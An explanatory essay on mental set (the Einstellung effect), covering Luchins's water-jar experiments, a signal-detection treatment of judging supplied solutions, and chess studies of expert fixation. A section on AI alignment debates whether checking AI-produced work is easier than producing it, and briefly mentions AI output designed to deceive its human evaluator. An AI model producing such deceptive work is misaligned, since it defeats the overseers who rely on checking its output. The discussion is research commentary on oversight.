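# Mental set in judging a supplied solution and in finding one unaided

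## Mental set, and the difference between finding a solution and judging one

A mental set is the tendency, produced by past experience, to approach a problem by a familiar method even when a better one exists. Psychologists often use the German word *Einstellung* for it and speak of the Einstellung effect. The habit is usually helpful. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) gives the example of somebody who has learned a good way to peel garlic and has no reason to try new techniques on every clove. The habit hinders people when the familiar method comes to mind so readily that a shorter or more suitable one never does.

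Research on mental set has mostly dealt with people looking for a solution themselves. Much skilled work instead involves judging a solution that has already been supplied. A referee reads a stranger's proof, a teacher marks an answer that reaches the right result by an odd route, and specialists score the answers of AI models so that developers can use the scores to train the models further. It is much less clear whether a mental set distorts these judgments the way it distorts a search.

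### Luchins's water jars

The standard demonstration of mental set comes from Abraham Luchins, an American psychologist and a student of Max Wertheimer, a founder of Gestalt psychology (a school that explained problem solving more by a person's grasp of the whole situation than by accumulated habit). Luchins tested thousands of people of all ages and published the results in 1942. *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving* (Shulman, 1951) reports that Zener and Duncker had run unpublished experiments of the same type in Berlin between 1925 and 1930.

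His participants had to imagine three jars of fixed capacity, without markings, and as much water as they liked. Suppose that the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the task is to measure out exactly 100. The solver fills the 127-unit jar, pours from it into the 21-unit jar, which leaves 106, and then fills the 3-unit jar from it twice:

127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100

If A, B and C stand for the three capacities in the order given, the rule is B − A − 2C. Luchins gave people five practice problems in a row that this rule solves, and they soon applied it quickly. Then he gave them jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and asked for 20. The rule still works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but so does 23 − 3. This is a two-solution problem, one that both the familiar method and a better, less familiar method will solve. After two such problems, he gave them jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and asked for 25. This is a one-solution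 problem, because the old rule gives 76 − 28 − 3 − 3 = 42 and only 28 − 3 works.

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts—Reality or myth?*, report that over 80% of the trained participants missed the shorter method on the two-solution problems and kept using the long one. On the one-solution problem, 64% of them failed, and many said that it had no solution. In a control group that had skipped the five practice problems, only 5% failed.

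The 80% is easier to explain away than the 64%. Shulman pointed out in 1951 that the long method takes only a few seconds once a person knows it, and that looking for a shortcut would probably take longer than the shortcut saves. Someone who works out 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 may therefore be making a sensible choice. That can't explain the 64%, because the old rule gives a wrong answer there, and the right answer needs a single subtraction that nearly everyone without the practice sees. So practice kept many people in the trained group from finding a solution they would otherwise have found.

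The size of the effect met with disbelief from the start. Luchins recalled in *On Being Wertheimer's Student* (1993) that one member of his thesis committee thought the statistics impossibly large and concluded that something must be wrong with the research. Luchins's adviser challenged the sceptic to pick any class and watch. Luchins ran the test in one of the sceptic's own large classes, and most of the students indicated by a show of hands that they had used the roundabout method. The sceptic was amazed but still insisted that there was an uncontrolled variable. A show of hands is weak evidence, and it concerns only the two-solution problems, but other laboratories have since repeated the basic finding many times.

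Later studies have not always reproduced Luchins's 64% failure rate on the one-solution problem. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, gave 81 American undergraduates, none of whom knew the puzzle, 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 practice problems before the test. After five, the number Luchins used, only 27% took the short route on both of the two-solution problems that came first, against 76% of those without practice. The students with five practice problems therefore showed the preference for the old rule, but they all solved the one-solution problem. Everyone in the ten-problem group solved it too, but success fell to 75% after twenty practice problems and 43% after forty. Among the unpractised students, 95% solved it, the same rate as in Luchins's control group.

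Luchins had claimed that the number of practice problems beyond the first makes no difference, and on this evidence he was wrong. The groups in the 2009 study averaged fewer than fourteen people, so the individual percentages are rough, but the fall with practice is clear. The safest reading of the jar research is that repetition reliably makes people stick with a working method and can also keep them from seeing the answer when that method stops working, though how often this happens varies a lot with the amount of practice and perhaps with the participants.

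Accounts of the control group also differ. In the 2008 paper, the controls started with the two-solution problems, so they could have found the shortcut there and reused it on the last problem. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, describes controls who received only the last problem. If the 2008 account is right, part of the gap between 64% and 5% might reflect a warm-up that helped the controls, as well as one that hurt the trained group.

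In *Investigating the effect of Mental Set on Insight Problem Solving*, Öllinger, Jones and Knoblich reserve "mental set" for the influence of problems that a person has just solved, and treat long-standing knowledge as a separate source of fixation. The jars produce a set in this narrow sense within a few minutes, while an experienced referee or doctor has habits built up over years. The definition at the head of this section covers both, and many researchers use the term that broadly, but evidence about one isn't automatically evidence about the other. Bilalić and colleagues make a related point in their 2008 paper. They note that solving five jar problems doesn't make anyone an expert, which was one of their reasons for studying chess.

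### Finding and judging

From here on, "finding" means producing a solution unaided, and "judging" means deciding whether a solution supplied by someone else is correct, or better than another. Luchins's participants were finding solutions.

A person judging a solution can be asked quite different questions. For example, a participant who has just finished the five practice problems might be looking at the jars of 23, 49 and 3 when a neighbour hands over a slip of paper that reads "23 − 3".

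The participant might have to say whether the slip is correct. This check takes one subtraction, and the slip contains everything needed for it, so it does not matter whether the participant would ever have thought of the method.

The participant might instead have to say whether the solution on the slip is better than his or her own, 49 − 23 − 3 − 3. That requires an agreed standard of "better", such as the number of pourings. By that standard the slip's solution is better, because it takes one pouring and the participant's takes three. The comparison is trivial with jars, but it becomes much harder when the standard is vague, as with the elegance of a proof or the soundness of a treatment plan. The judge's attachment to his or her own answer can then influence the judgment more.

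Suppose instead that the slip reads "49 − 23 − 3 − 3" and the neighbour asks whether this is the best possible solution. To say yes, the judge has to look for a shorter solution and fail to find one, which takes the same kind of search as solving the problem unaided. Whatever a mental set does to that search, it seems bound to do to the verdict as well. Expert chess players have insisted that a well-known checkmate was the quickest available when a shorter one was on the board. It is much harder to guess whether a mental set also affects someone who only has to judge whether a solution is correct, or to compare two finished solutions.

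A judge of correctness can make two errors. A false rejection is judging a correct solution wrong, and a false acceptance is judging a wrong solution correct. A mental set could plausibly produce either. A judge who knows only one method might reject a sound solution because it looks nothing like that method, or accept a faulty one because it resembles that method. With the jars of 28, 76 and 3, the proposed solution "76 − 28 − 3 − 3" has the form that the practice problems taught people to expect. A judge who recognised the form and did not do the arithmetic would accept an answer that is off by 17.

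### Sensitivity and response bias

A count of errors does not by itself show what is wrong with a judge. Someone who rejects many good unfamiliar solutions may be unable to tell good ones from bad. But the cause may also be a general wariness of unfamiliar work, good and bad alike. Psychologists keep these apart with signal detection theory, a framework that they took over from radar research in the 1950s. Sensitivity is how well a judge tells correct solutions from wrong ones. Response bias is the judge's general readiness to say "correct", whatever the solution's merit. (The same distinction matters for belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable.)

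The theory assumes that every solution gives the judge some impression of soundness, which varies from one solution to the next. Among wrong solutions, the impressions follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Among correct solutions, the curve has the same width but a mean that is higher by an amount called d′ ("d-prime"). The judge sets a cut-off k and accepts any solution whose impression lies above it. The judge can do well when d′ is large, because the curves hardly overlap, and is guessing when d′ is 0.

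Neither d′ nor k is directly visible, but both follow from two rates that an experimenter can count: H, the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts, and F, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepts. Let z(p) be the point on a standard bell curve that has a proportion p of the curve below it, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. The share of wrong solutions above the cut-off is F, which puts k at −z(F). The share of correct solutions above it is H, which puts k at d′ − z(H). Setting the two equal gives

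d′ = z(H) − z(F)

For response bias the usual measure is the criterion c, the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between the two curves:

c = k − d′/2 = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

A judge with c = 0 makes both types of error equally often. Below zero the judge is lenient, and above zero strict.

A hypothetical judge reads many solutions, some by a method she uses herself and others by one she has rarely met. Each group includes both correct and wrong solutions. She accepts 90% of the correct solutions and 30% of the wrong ones when the method is familiar, but 60% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones when it is unfamiliar.

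For the familiar method, z(0.90) = 1.282 and z(0.30) = −0.524, so

d′ = 1.282 − (−0.524) = 1.81

c = −(1.282 − 0.524) / 2 = −0.38

For the unfamiliar method, z(0.60) = 0.253 and z(0.05) = −1.645, so

d′ = 0.253 − (−1.645) = 1.90

c = −(0.253 − 1.645) / 2 = 0.70

| Method | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | −0.38 |
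| Unfamiliar | 60% | 5% | 1.90 | 0.70 |

Her sensitivity is practically the same for both methods (even with a hundred correct and a hundred wrong solutions by each method, chance alone would move d′ by 0.2 or so). Her false rejections have gone from 10% to 40% because she has become much stricter, not because she cannot recognise good work in an unfamiliar form. If she had accepted 60% of the correct unfamiliar solutions and still 30% of the wrong ones, d′ would have dropped to 0.78, which would indicate a real loss of discernment.

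An experimenter who shows judges only correct solutions therefore cannot tell the two explanations apart, because there is no F to put into the formula. This mistake is easy to make when the interesting cases are good ideas that people rejected.

Strictness is not always a fault. If nine in ten of the unfamiliar solutions in her pile are correct, she gives the right verdict on 63.5% of them, but she would be right on 88% if she used the more lenient rates she applies to familiar work. If only one in ten is correct, she would be right on 91.5% with the strict rates and 72% with the lenient ones. A judge who has learned that strange-looking solutions usually turn out to be wrong may do well to be wary of them, even though she will reject some good ones.

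The calculation can't distinguish between two explanations for a shift in c. The judge may have decided to demand more of unfamiliar work, or her cut-off may have stayed where it was while every unfamiliar solution, right or wrong, struck her as about one unit less sound. She could perhaps correct a change of policy if somebody told her about it. The second effect would be part of how the solutions look to her, and a mental set could plausibly work in that way.

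### What the jar experiments leave open

When a mental set keeps people from finding a method, does it also make them worse at judging that method when someone else supplies it? If their judgments do get worse, are they less sensitive to whether the method is correct, or only less willing to say "correct"?

Luchins's results cannot settle either part, because he counted the solutions people produced and did not ask them to judge a supplied one. The people who wrongly called the last problem impossible were judging the problem itself, after failing to solve it. The jar problems would also be a poor test of judging, since anyone who can subtract can check an answer in seconds, and nearly everyone would judge nearly every answer correctly.

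Luchins did show some participants the shorter method afterwards, and *Overcoming cognitive set bias requires more than seeing an alternative strategy* (Pope-Caldwell and Washburn, 2022) quotes a few of their replies. One was "You did not teach us that method." Another participant complained that Luchins should have shown the other way too if he wanted people to use it. Both were complaining about what the exercise had seemed to allow, and neither disputed that the shorter method works. However, a few remarks made after the fact are weak evidence.

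Pope-Caldwell and Washburn used a wordless task similar to the jar task, in which students learned a three-step sequence of clicks and could later skip straight to the last step. They showed 34 students a video of the shortcut, and ten still did not adopt it. The experiment measured whether students used the shortcut, but nobody asked those ten whether it was correct, and a person can think a method is correct and still keep using the old one.

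## Why a mental set might or might not affect judgement

Judging a solution takes several steps, and a mental set need not affect all of them. A careful judge does roughly the following:

1. Represent the problem, which means working out what is given, what is wanted and which moves are allowed.
2. Follow the proposed solution and see what each of its moves does.
3. Check that each move is correct.
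4. Compare the result with a solution of one's own, if one has one.
5. Decide when to stop checking and give a verdict.

In practice, people judging a solution skip some of these steps or combine them. The list is only meant to show where a habit could affect their judgement.

### Where a set could get in

A mental set can affect judgement by changing how a person understands the task. One of the participants who complained to Luchins had apparently taken the jar problems for an exercise in the taught rule. A judge who understands the task that way could reject 23 − 3 without making an arithmetic mistake.

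A well-known puzzle shows how misreading a problem can affect judgement. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer that first comes to mind is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. A judge who misread the puzzle as "the bat costs $1" would add 1.00 and 0.05, get 1.05 instead of 1.10, and reject the correct answer. The same judge would add 1.00 and 0.10 and accept the wrong one. Both sums are right, so the errors come from the misreading. The puzzle's wording causes this misreading, not a practised method, so it isn't a mental set in the strict sense, but a set that changed how a judge read a problem would cause the same errors.

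A reader following a solution can also see what they expect to see. Bilalić and colleagues mention a 1949 experiment in which Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed participants playing cards with the colours reversed. Even after a full second, participants reported many of the cards in their usual colour, such as a black three of hearts as red. A judge who accepts a faulty slip because it has the form of the practised rule may be making the same kind of mistake.

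A mental set has little effect on a judge who checks every move, because the arithmetic comes out the same whatever method the judge is used to. But nobody checks every move of a long proof or a large program with equal care. The judge has to choose where to look closely, and probably chooses the places where the familiar method tends to go wrong.

The comparison with one's own answer is harder to assess, because some preference for that answer is reasonable. Suppose a judge gets 90% of problems right and a proposer gets 60% right, their errors are independent, and they never give the same wrong answer. They disagree on 46% of the problems. The judge is right and the proposer wrong on 36% of the problems, or 78% of the disagreements. If the judge is right only 36% of the time, like Luchins's trained participants on the last jar problem, the judge is right in just 18% of the disagreements.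 The judge cannot tell that this is a problem he or she is likely to get wrong, and so sides with his or her own answer as usual.

Finally, a set could affect when a judge stops checking a solution. She may stop sooner if it looks familiar than if it looks odd. This need not make her simply stricter, like the hypothetical judge in the previous section. The extra time spent on unfamiliar solutions could even make her better at telling whether they are correct, while she misses flaws in familiar ones.

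### The case that it distorts judgment

In their 2010 paper on the mechanism of the set effect, Bilalić and colleagues argue that a familiar-looking problem calls up a schema, a stored body of knowledge about how to deal with problems of that kind. The schema then directs attention towards the features it uses and away from the others. Their evidence is the eye movements of chess players, who kept looking at the squares involved in a familiar solution while they believed they were searching for a better one. Because what the players notice tends to fit the schema, they grow more confident in it and have less reason to look elsewhere, without being aware that this is happening.

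All of that concerns finding a solution, but the three psychologists add that a similar mechanism may explain how people treat evidence once they hold a view. They cite Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, who found in 1979 that people demand less of evidence that supports their opinion than of evidence against it. They also cite Philip Tetlock's political experts, who kept their theories and discounted the evidence when their predictions failed, and doctors who form an early opinion and then miss symptoms that don't fit it. If the mechanism is the same, a judge with a familiar solution in mind is likely to discount a different solution that is supplied, just as people discount evidence that doesn't fit their view.

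They proposed this but left testing it to future work, which could, for instance, record eye movements during tasks on reasoning and confirmation bias (the tendency to seek or interpret evidence in a way that favours what one already believes). The mechanism may be uncertain even for the original effect. In a September 2022 conference abstract, Bilalić and colleagues wrote that researchers had replicated the effect many times but knew little about the cognitive mechanism behind it.

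The weak point in the argument is the step from people looking in the wrong place to people misjudging what somebody points out. Eye movements show where people look when nobody directs them. A neighbour who hands over a slip reading "23 − 3" has directed the judge to the right place, so a bias in where the judge would otherwise have looked no longer matters. To predict a distorted verdict, one must also claim that people dismiss a misfitting item even after seeing it. Bilalić and colleagues do claim this, writing that things which do not fit are "either not noticed, or if they are, discarded".

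Failing to notice something is different from habitually dismissing it, and pointing it out corrects only the first. The eye movements are evidence only for the failure to notice. The paper's evidence for dismissal is its examples from politics, science and medicine, which have other possible explanations. Tetlock's experts had reputations to protect, and the participants in the 1979 study had firm opinions on capital punishment, whereas nobody has much at stake in the formula B − A − 2C.

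The attention bias could still affect how people judge a supplied solution. The solution draws attention to its own moves but not to its mistakes, which the judge still has to find, and a set interferes with search. If only the attention part of the theory is right, a set should do more to make judges accept flawed solutions of a familiar kind than to make them reject sound ones of an unfamiliar kind. Explaining the cases people usually worry about, in which experts reject a good new idea, would then require the less well supported half of the theory.

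### The case that it doesn't

The simplest argument on the other side is that a supplied solution saves the judge the trouble of thinking of it.

In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber propose more broadly that human reasoning evolved mainly for exchanging arguments, and only secondarily for improving a lone thinker's beliefs. They start from the idea that communication survives only if it benefits both sides, and a listener who believes everything is easy to exploit. Listeners therefore judge how far to trust a speaker and check new claims against what they already believe. These checks would also lead them to reject true and useful claims from people they have no special reason to trust. Arguments solve this problem because a listener who can follow the reasons does not have to rely on trust.

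On this account, people who want to convince others do best to look for reasons that favour their own view, so they can be expected to produce one-sided arguments. People hearing an argument benefit from telling good arguments from bad ones. In a later review, *The Argumentative Theory* (2016), Mercier calls people "biased and lazy" when they produce arguments and "objective and demanding" when they evaluate other people's. Mercier and Heintz describe scientists in the same way in *Scientists’ Argumentative Reasoning* (2013).

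Much of the evidence is about persuasion. Mercier and Sperber describe a 1979 experiment in which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo gave students either strong or weak arguments for a compulsory final-year exam. A strong argument was that graduate schools prefer applicants who have passed such an exam. A weak one was a graduate student's remark that undergraduates should have to take an exam because graduate students do. The strong arguments persuaded the students whom the exam would affect much more than the weak ones did.

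The evidence closest to judging a supplied solution comes from studies of groups. In the Wason selection task, people decide which cards to turn over to test a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". About 10% get it right alone, while Mercier and Sperber report a success rate of 80% when people work in groups. They attribute this to "truth wins", in which one member who has understood the problem convinces everyone else. The transcripts suggest that most of the others change their minds only once somebody has shown them that their first answer was wrong, rather than deferring to whoever seems clever.

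This can't be the whole explanation for the 80%. If one person in ten solves the task alone, a group of five has a 41% chance of containing at least one solver (1 − 0.9⁵), and a group of four has a 34% chance. Even if the solver always convinced the others, the groups would fall well short of 80%. Some groups must have worked the answer out together, and Mercier and Sperber note that in many cases no member had the right answer at the start. The group results therefore mix judging with finding. Giving each person a finished argument, as Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues later did, is a cleaner test.

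There are other reasons not to rely too heavily on this theory here. It deals mainly with opinions and the arguments for them, whereas a mental set is a habit of method that people may not even know they have. Mercier also says that people examine arguments poorly when they already agree with the conclusion, and a judge who expects a familiar solution and is given one is in much the same position. He lists as an open question whether prior belief in a conclusion, or trust in its source, biases how people evaluate an argument when they first hear it, which is very close to what we would need to know about a mental set.

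He also explains why people sometimes hear a good argument and keep their view, or even hold it more strongly. In his account, they evaluate the argument fairly, then think of counterarguments that nobody is there to answer. This may well be true, but it makes the claim that people evaluate arguments objectively hard to refute, because any bad verdict can be attributed to what the judge thought of afterwards. In refereeing, it makes little practical difference whether the fault lies in the evaluation or in the later counterarguments, because the author still receives a rejection.

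The two theories can be reconciled if a set mainly affects what judges come up with themselves, such as alternatives, objections and places to check, and leaves their assessment of the supplied solution largely unchanged. A set would then matter more for verdicts that require judges to come up with more themselves.

### Claims that a short check settles and claims that need a search

If the jars hold 23, 49 and 3 units and the target is 20, one subtraction is enough to check whether 23 − 3 works. Checking the claim that 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 is the shortest route requires a search for shorter ones, which is brief enough to write out in full.

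The judge can begin with the routes that take a single pouring. There are only three ways to pour from a full jar into a smaller empty one:

49 − 23 = 26

49 − 3 = 46

23 − 3 = 20

The last line refutes the claim. All five practice problems began by filling the B jar, which here holds 49 units. A judge who starts from that jar out of habit will try the first two lines, see that neither gives 20, and perhaps conclude that there is no shortcut. The judge's subtractions would be correct, but the conclusion would be wrong because they never tried the last line.

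The distinction also explains why a critic can help. Once someone asks "what about 23 − 3?", the judge can check the suggestion with one subtraction. A single example from anybody is enough to refute a false claim that nothing better exists. Confirming a true one means going through the alternatives or finding a general argument that rules them all out, which is easy with three jars but may not be feasible with a treatment plan or a chess position.

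Many ordinary judgements require a search, even when their wording doesn't suggest one. Saying that a program does what it should is a claim about every input a user might type. Approving a proof means judging that no step has a gap, which a patient referee could check line by line, but approving a diagnosis also means judging that no other disease fits the symptoms better. So even judging correctness is rarely as straightforward as checking 23 − 3.

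### The dispute over evaluation and generation

Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, have been arguing about the closely related question of whether people could hand difficult research to AI systems and do only the checking themselves. They usually call finding a solution "generation" and judging one "evaluation" or "verification". Their dispute isn't about mental set, but several of the arguments also apply here.

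In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, called it "a very general principle" that evaluation is easier than generation. Part of his support comes from computer science, where most researchers believe that many problems have solutions a computer can check quickly but can't find quickly. He also gave everyday examples, such as spectators who can see who is winning a game they could never play so well, and a customer who can compare two smartphones without being able to build one.

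His example from research was peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. A paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours or more to write and about 12 hours in total to review. Yet two committees that judged the same papers agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept them, and 94% of the time on which deserved a talk or other special recognition.

Those figures are less impressive than they sound. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, the two would still agree on 62.5% of them (0.25² + 0.75²). Chance agreement is even higher for a rare honour. Two committees that each picked 3 papers in 100 at random would agree about 94% of the time. The 77% probably reflects some real discernment, but it doesn't show that the committees were right, because two committees that shared a habit of mind would turn down the same unusual paper.

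Leike himself named exceptions, such as that it is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a signature is really yours. He also thought that work designed to deceive the evaluator could be much harder to judge, and that it might be easier to rewrite code than to find a hidden flaw in it without running it. In a later interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said more cautiously that the principle holds "for a lot of tasks that we care about".

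John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected to the principle in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. His counterexample was the task of writing a computer program that halts, meaning it eventually stops running. Such a program is easy to write, but Alan Turing proved that no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it halts. Wentworth thought people had drawn the principle from problems selected because their solutions are easy to check.

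One commenter on his post pointed out that the person who checks can set conditions. If it is unclear whether a program halts, the checker can send it back and ask for a clearer one or for a proof. This is a sensible policy for avoiding false acceptances, and it may be the right one when mistakes are dangerous. However, it also leads to false rejections, and a judge with a mental set would make more of them than necessary, since a solution can seem unclear only because it doesn't use the judge's method.

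Another exchange under the post was about the difference between finding a flaw and confirming one. It is hard to tell whether code has a security hole, but fairly easy to confirm a hole that somebody has pointed out. Leike relies on this difference in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* when he suggests that a second AI model could point out possible bugs for people to assess. A sceptical commenter replied to Wentworth's critics that fixing one confirmed bug after another never gives a reason to believe that the code has none left. The second model turns one search into many short checks, but establishing that nothing is wrong still requires a search.

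Wentworth returned to the subject in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (June 2024), which compares his views with those of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who is more hopeful about delegation. He wrote that if he picked a household object at random and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find that it was bad in some way that mattered to him and that he had not noticed, because "I don’t know what to pay attention to". This resembles the attention account of mental set, except that Wentworth lacks the knowledge to spot the defect, whereas a chess master with a set has the knowledge and doesn't use it. A mental set can therefore cause Wentworth's problem even among experts, the people one would normally ask to solve it.

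His readers disagreed with him about the household goods, and one said that learning more about popular products mostly turned up merits he had missed. Another said that people who produce their own solutions can stay within the methods they understand, but when they check someone else's solution they have to deal with whatever method it uses. That could make judging a solution harder than finding one for someone with only one well-practised method.

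More recent work has dealt more with which tasks are easy to check than with whether the principle holds in general. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, sorts tasks this way in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A sudoku is far easier to check than to solve, checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as computing it, and a new diet takes a moment to propose but years to test. Wei stresses that preparation can make checking easier, as when someone writes an answer key for a maths problem or a good set of tests for a program. An answer key should also keep the judge's habits from affecting the verdict, but only if it records the result and not the method. A key that listed 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 as the model answer would build the mental set into the marking.

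In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike, by then at Anthropic, was more optimistic about alignment overall, but he reported little progress in 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", meaning difficult work without a clear standard of success. He also said that current methods depend on people being able to read and understand what the models produce. He expected that people would still be able to do this for an AI system that does alignment research about as well as people do, because those checking its work are experts in the field.

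A commenter on the post doubted that this would be enough. The commenter argued that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, and that a field relying on one AI model or a few similar ones would lose that protection. The same concern applies to human experts with the same training. If two referees learned to look for errors in the same places, the second will seldom catch what the first missed.

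## What the chess experiments tested

Luchins's participants had practised their rule for a few minutes, whereas strong chess players have spent years building their habits. Chess ratings also measure skill closely enough for an experimenter to work out how much a habit harms a player's performance.

Bilalić and colleagues also chose chess because they thought earlier studies of rigid experts had mostly tested people outside their own field. In one, researchers changed the rules of bridge, and the expert players still beat the novices but had more trouble adapting to the deeper changes. In another, people who knew a lot about baseball did worse on word puzzles whose clues misleadingly suggested baseball. But a bridge expert is not an expert in a game with new rules, and knowing about baseball does not make someone an expert at word puzzles. Chess masters studying a chess position are doing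 what they trained for.

### A mate in five and a mate in three

In chess, an attack on the king is a check, and the opponent has to deal with it at once. White wins by checkmate, or "mate", which is a check that the Black king cannot escape. Players name each square by its column, a to h, and its row, 1 to 8.

In the 2008 experiment White has a queen on e2, a knight on g5 and a bishop far away on b2. The Black king stands on g8, next to the corner, behind pawns on g7 and h7. White can force mate in five moves:

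1. The queen goes to e6 and gives check. The king steps into the corner, h8.
2. The knight goes to f7 and gives check. The king steps back to g8.
3. The knight goes to h6, so that the knight and the queen both attack the king. The king returns to the corner.
4. The queen goes to g8, right beside the king. The king can't take it because the knight guards that square, so a Black rook has to. The rook now occupies the only square the king could have used.
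5. The knight goes back to f7 and gives check. Black's own pieces hem the king in, and the game is over.

This is the smothered mate, which every young player learns and which people remember because White gives up the queen, the strongest piece. The other solution begins with the same queen move, and the king again goes to the corner. The queen then moves to h6, threatening to take the pawn on h7, with the knight's support, or the pawn on g7, with the bishop's support. Either capture is mate. The g7 pawn can't take the queen because it is shielding the king from the bishop. Black cannot stop both threats in one move, so White mates on move three. The queen's move to h6 doesn't give check, which may be partly why it is harder to think of than a series of checks.

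That position is the two-solution problem. The experimenters turned it into a one-solution problem by moving one Black bishop from c6 to h5, where it guards f7. The knight can no longer go there safely, so the smothered mate fails, but the mate in three still works.

The idea came from 1990 experiments by the psychologist Pertti Saariluoma, which Bilalić and colleagues summarise. He gave twelve players four positions that they could win by smothered mate, and then one that also allowed two shorter mates. Ten of the twelve missed both shorter mates. Next, half the players practised positions that used one of the shorter mates, and half practised the other. When they saw the position with all three mates again, each group found the mate it had just practised but still missed the other shorter one. The practice had apparently replaced one mental set with another.

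In another of Saariluoma's experiments, which used other kinds of position, players who could see a familiar solution chose the best one only 11% of the time. A matched group chose it 69% of the time after a small change to the position had disabled the familiar solution. Each group had only six players, and few of Saariluoma's players were very strong. He had also told them to find a mate as fast as possible, which gave them little reason to look beyond the first one they saw.

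### What the familiar solution cost

Bilalić and colleagues removed the time pressure by giving 34 strong players as long as they wanted to find the shortest way to win. They recorded the players thinking aloud. Players who missed the short mate then got the one-solution problem. Another 24 players, of average to good club strength, tried only the one-solution problem. The ratings use the Elo system, which has a mean of about 1500 and a standard deviation of about 200.

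| Group | Average rating | Found the short mate, two-solution problem | Found it, one-solution problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 2554 | 6 of 6 | – |
| International Masters | 2443 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| Masters | 2305 | 2 of 11 | 9 of 9 |
| Candidate Masters | 2129 | 0 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| Class A | 1895 | – | 5 of 8 |
| Class B | 1677 | – | 1 of 8 |
| Class C | 1506 | – | 0 of 8 |

All 23 players who missed the short mate found it once the smothered mate was no longer possible, so they knew enough to find it. The Candidate Masters took two minutes on average, compared with 23 seconds for the International Masters.

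The researchers measured the size of the effect by finding weaker players who did about as well on the one-solution problem as stronger players did on the two-solution problem. Among players given the two-solution problem, International Masters matched Class A players, Masters matched Class B players, and Candidate Masters matched Class C players. Each pair is about three standard deviations apart, or 600 rating points. By the standard Elo formula, the weaker player in such a pair would expect to score about 3 points in a hundred games against the stronger one.

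I would not rely heavily on the exact figure from this one position. Candidate Masters and Class C players both scored zero, which could also have happened if the true gap had been larger. The other two pairs compare three players out of six with five out of eight, and two out of eleven with one out of eight. The grandmasters' perfect score is also less reliable than it looks. A curve the researchers fitted to all the results gives an average grandmaster only a 64% chance of finding the short mate, and at that rate six grandmasters would all succeed about 7% of the time.

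A second experiment, with different players and more ordinary positions, supports the estimate better. Thirty-six experts had five minutes to find the best move in each of several positions. In one, a knight check wins some material, but a queen sacrifice forces mate in three. Across the four harder positions, the International Masters and grandmasters found the best move 92% of the time, the Masters 69% and the Candidate Masters 35%. On the one-solution versions, the Class A, B and C players scored 91%, 66% and 47%. The groups with similar scores again differ in skill by roughly three standard deviations, but this result comes from four positions and no group scored zero. On a fifth, easier position, every expert found the best move, so a familiar solution hides a better one only when the better one is fairly hard for that player to see.

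The strongest players escaped the effect without searching longer. In the first experiment, everybody noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for something quicker. The grandmasters found the short mate after a median of 7 more seconds. The players who missed it searched for 8 or 9 seconds before announcing that the smothered mate was the shortest. Stronger players evidently searched more effectively in about the same time. The researchers conclude that the remedy for inflexibility is more expertise, but these results support that only for finding a solution unaided.

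### Where the players looked

A player who reports searching for a better move can't say why the search failed, so the researchers recorded eye movements as well. They tested two new groups of Candidate Masters, one on each version of the smothered-mate position. Everyone in the one-solution group found the short mate, but no one in the two-solution group did. The two-solution group had five players, according to Bilalić and McLeod.

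Some squares matter only for the smothered mate (f7, g8 and g5) and others only for the short one (b2, g7, h6 and h7). Bilalić and colleagues report from the recordings that the two-solution players kept looking at the smothered-mate squares throughout, even when they said they were searching for something else, and spent little time on the short-mate squares. The one-solution players at first divided their looking evenly between the two sets, then turned to the short-mate squares shortly before announcing that mate.

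The familiar solution also slowed experts after it was no longer available. According to a note in the 2010 paper, experts who started with the one-solution problem solved it in 37 seconds, whereas a group of similar strength that had already struggled with the two-solution problem needed 78. Having seen nearly the same position before should have helped the slower group. The popular article by Bilalić and McLeod also gives a figure of 37 seconds, but as the average time players took to settle on the smothered mate. The 2010 version is probably right, since it reports both times and explains the comparison, though the two figures could also match by coincidence.

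Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested the idea on 17 experts, with an average Canadian rating of 2223, and 17 novices, who were active club players without a rating. Each player had up to three minutes to choose White's best move in each of twelve positions. Eight of the positions were included to disguise the experiment's purpose. In each of the other four, White seemed to have a familiar mating attack in one corner, but Black's defenders prevented it, and the best move was elsewhere on the board.

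In one of these positions, the tempting move, a bishop check on a7, was decent but not best. Eight of the 17 experts and eight of the 17 novices chose it. In the other three, the tempting moves were blunders, and all the experts and most of the novices avoided them. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that a blunder gives players feedback that the familiar idea doesn't work, whereas a decent move gives them no reason to keep looking.

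That explanation needs a qualification. In the second experiment of 2008, one familiar move loses the game by force, yet three of the twelve strongest players still failed to find the best move in that position. Presumably the refutation was harder to see there. Players seem to be protected when a familiar idea has a visible flaw, but one with a deeply hidden flaw can still mislead them.

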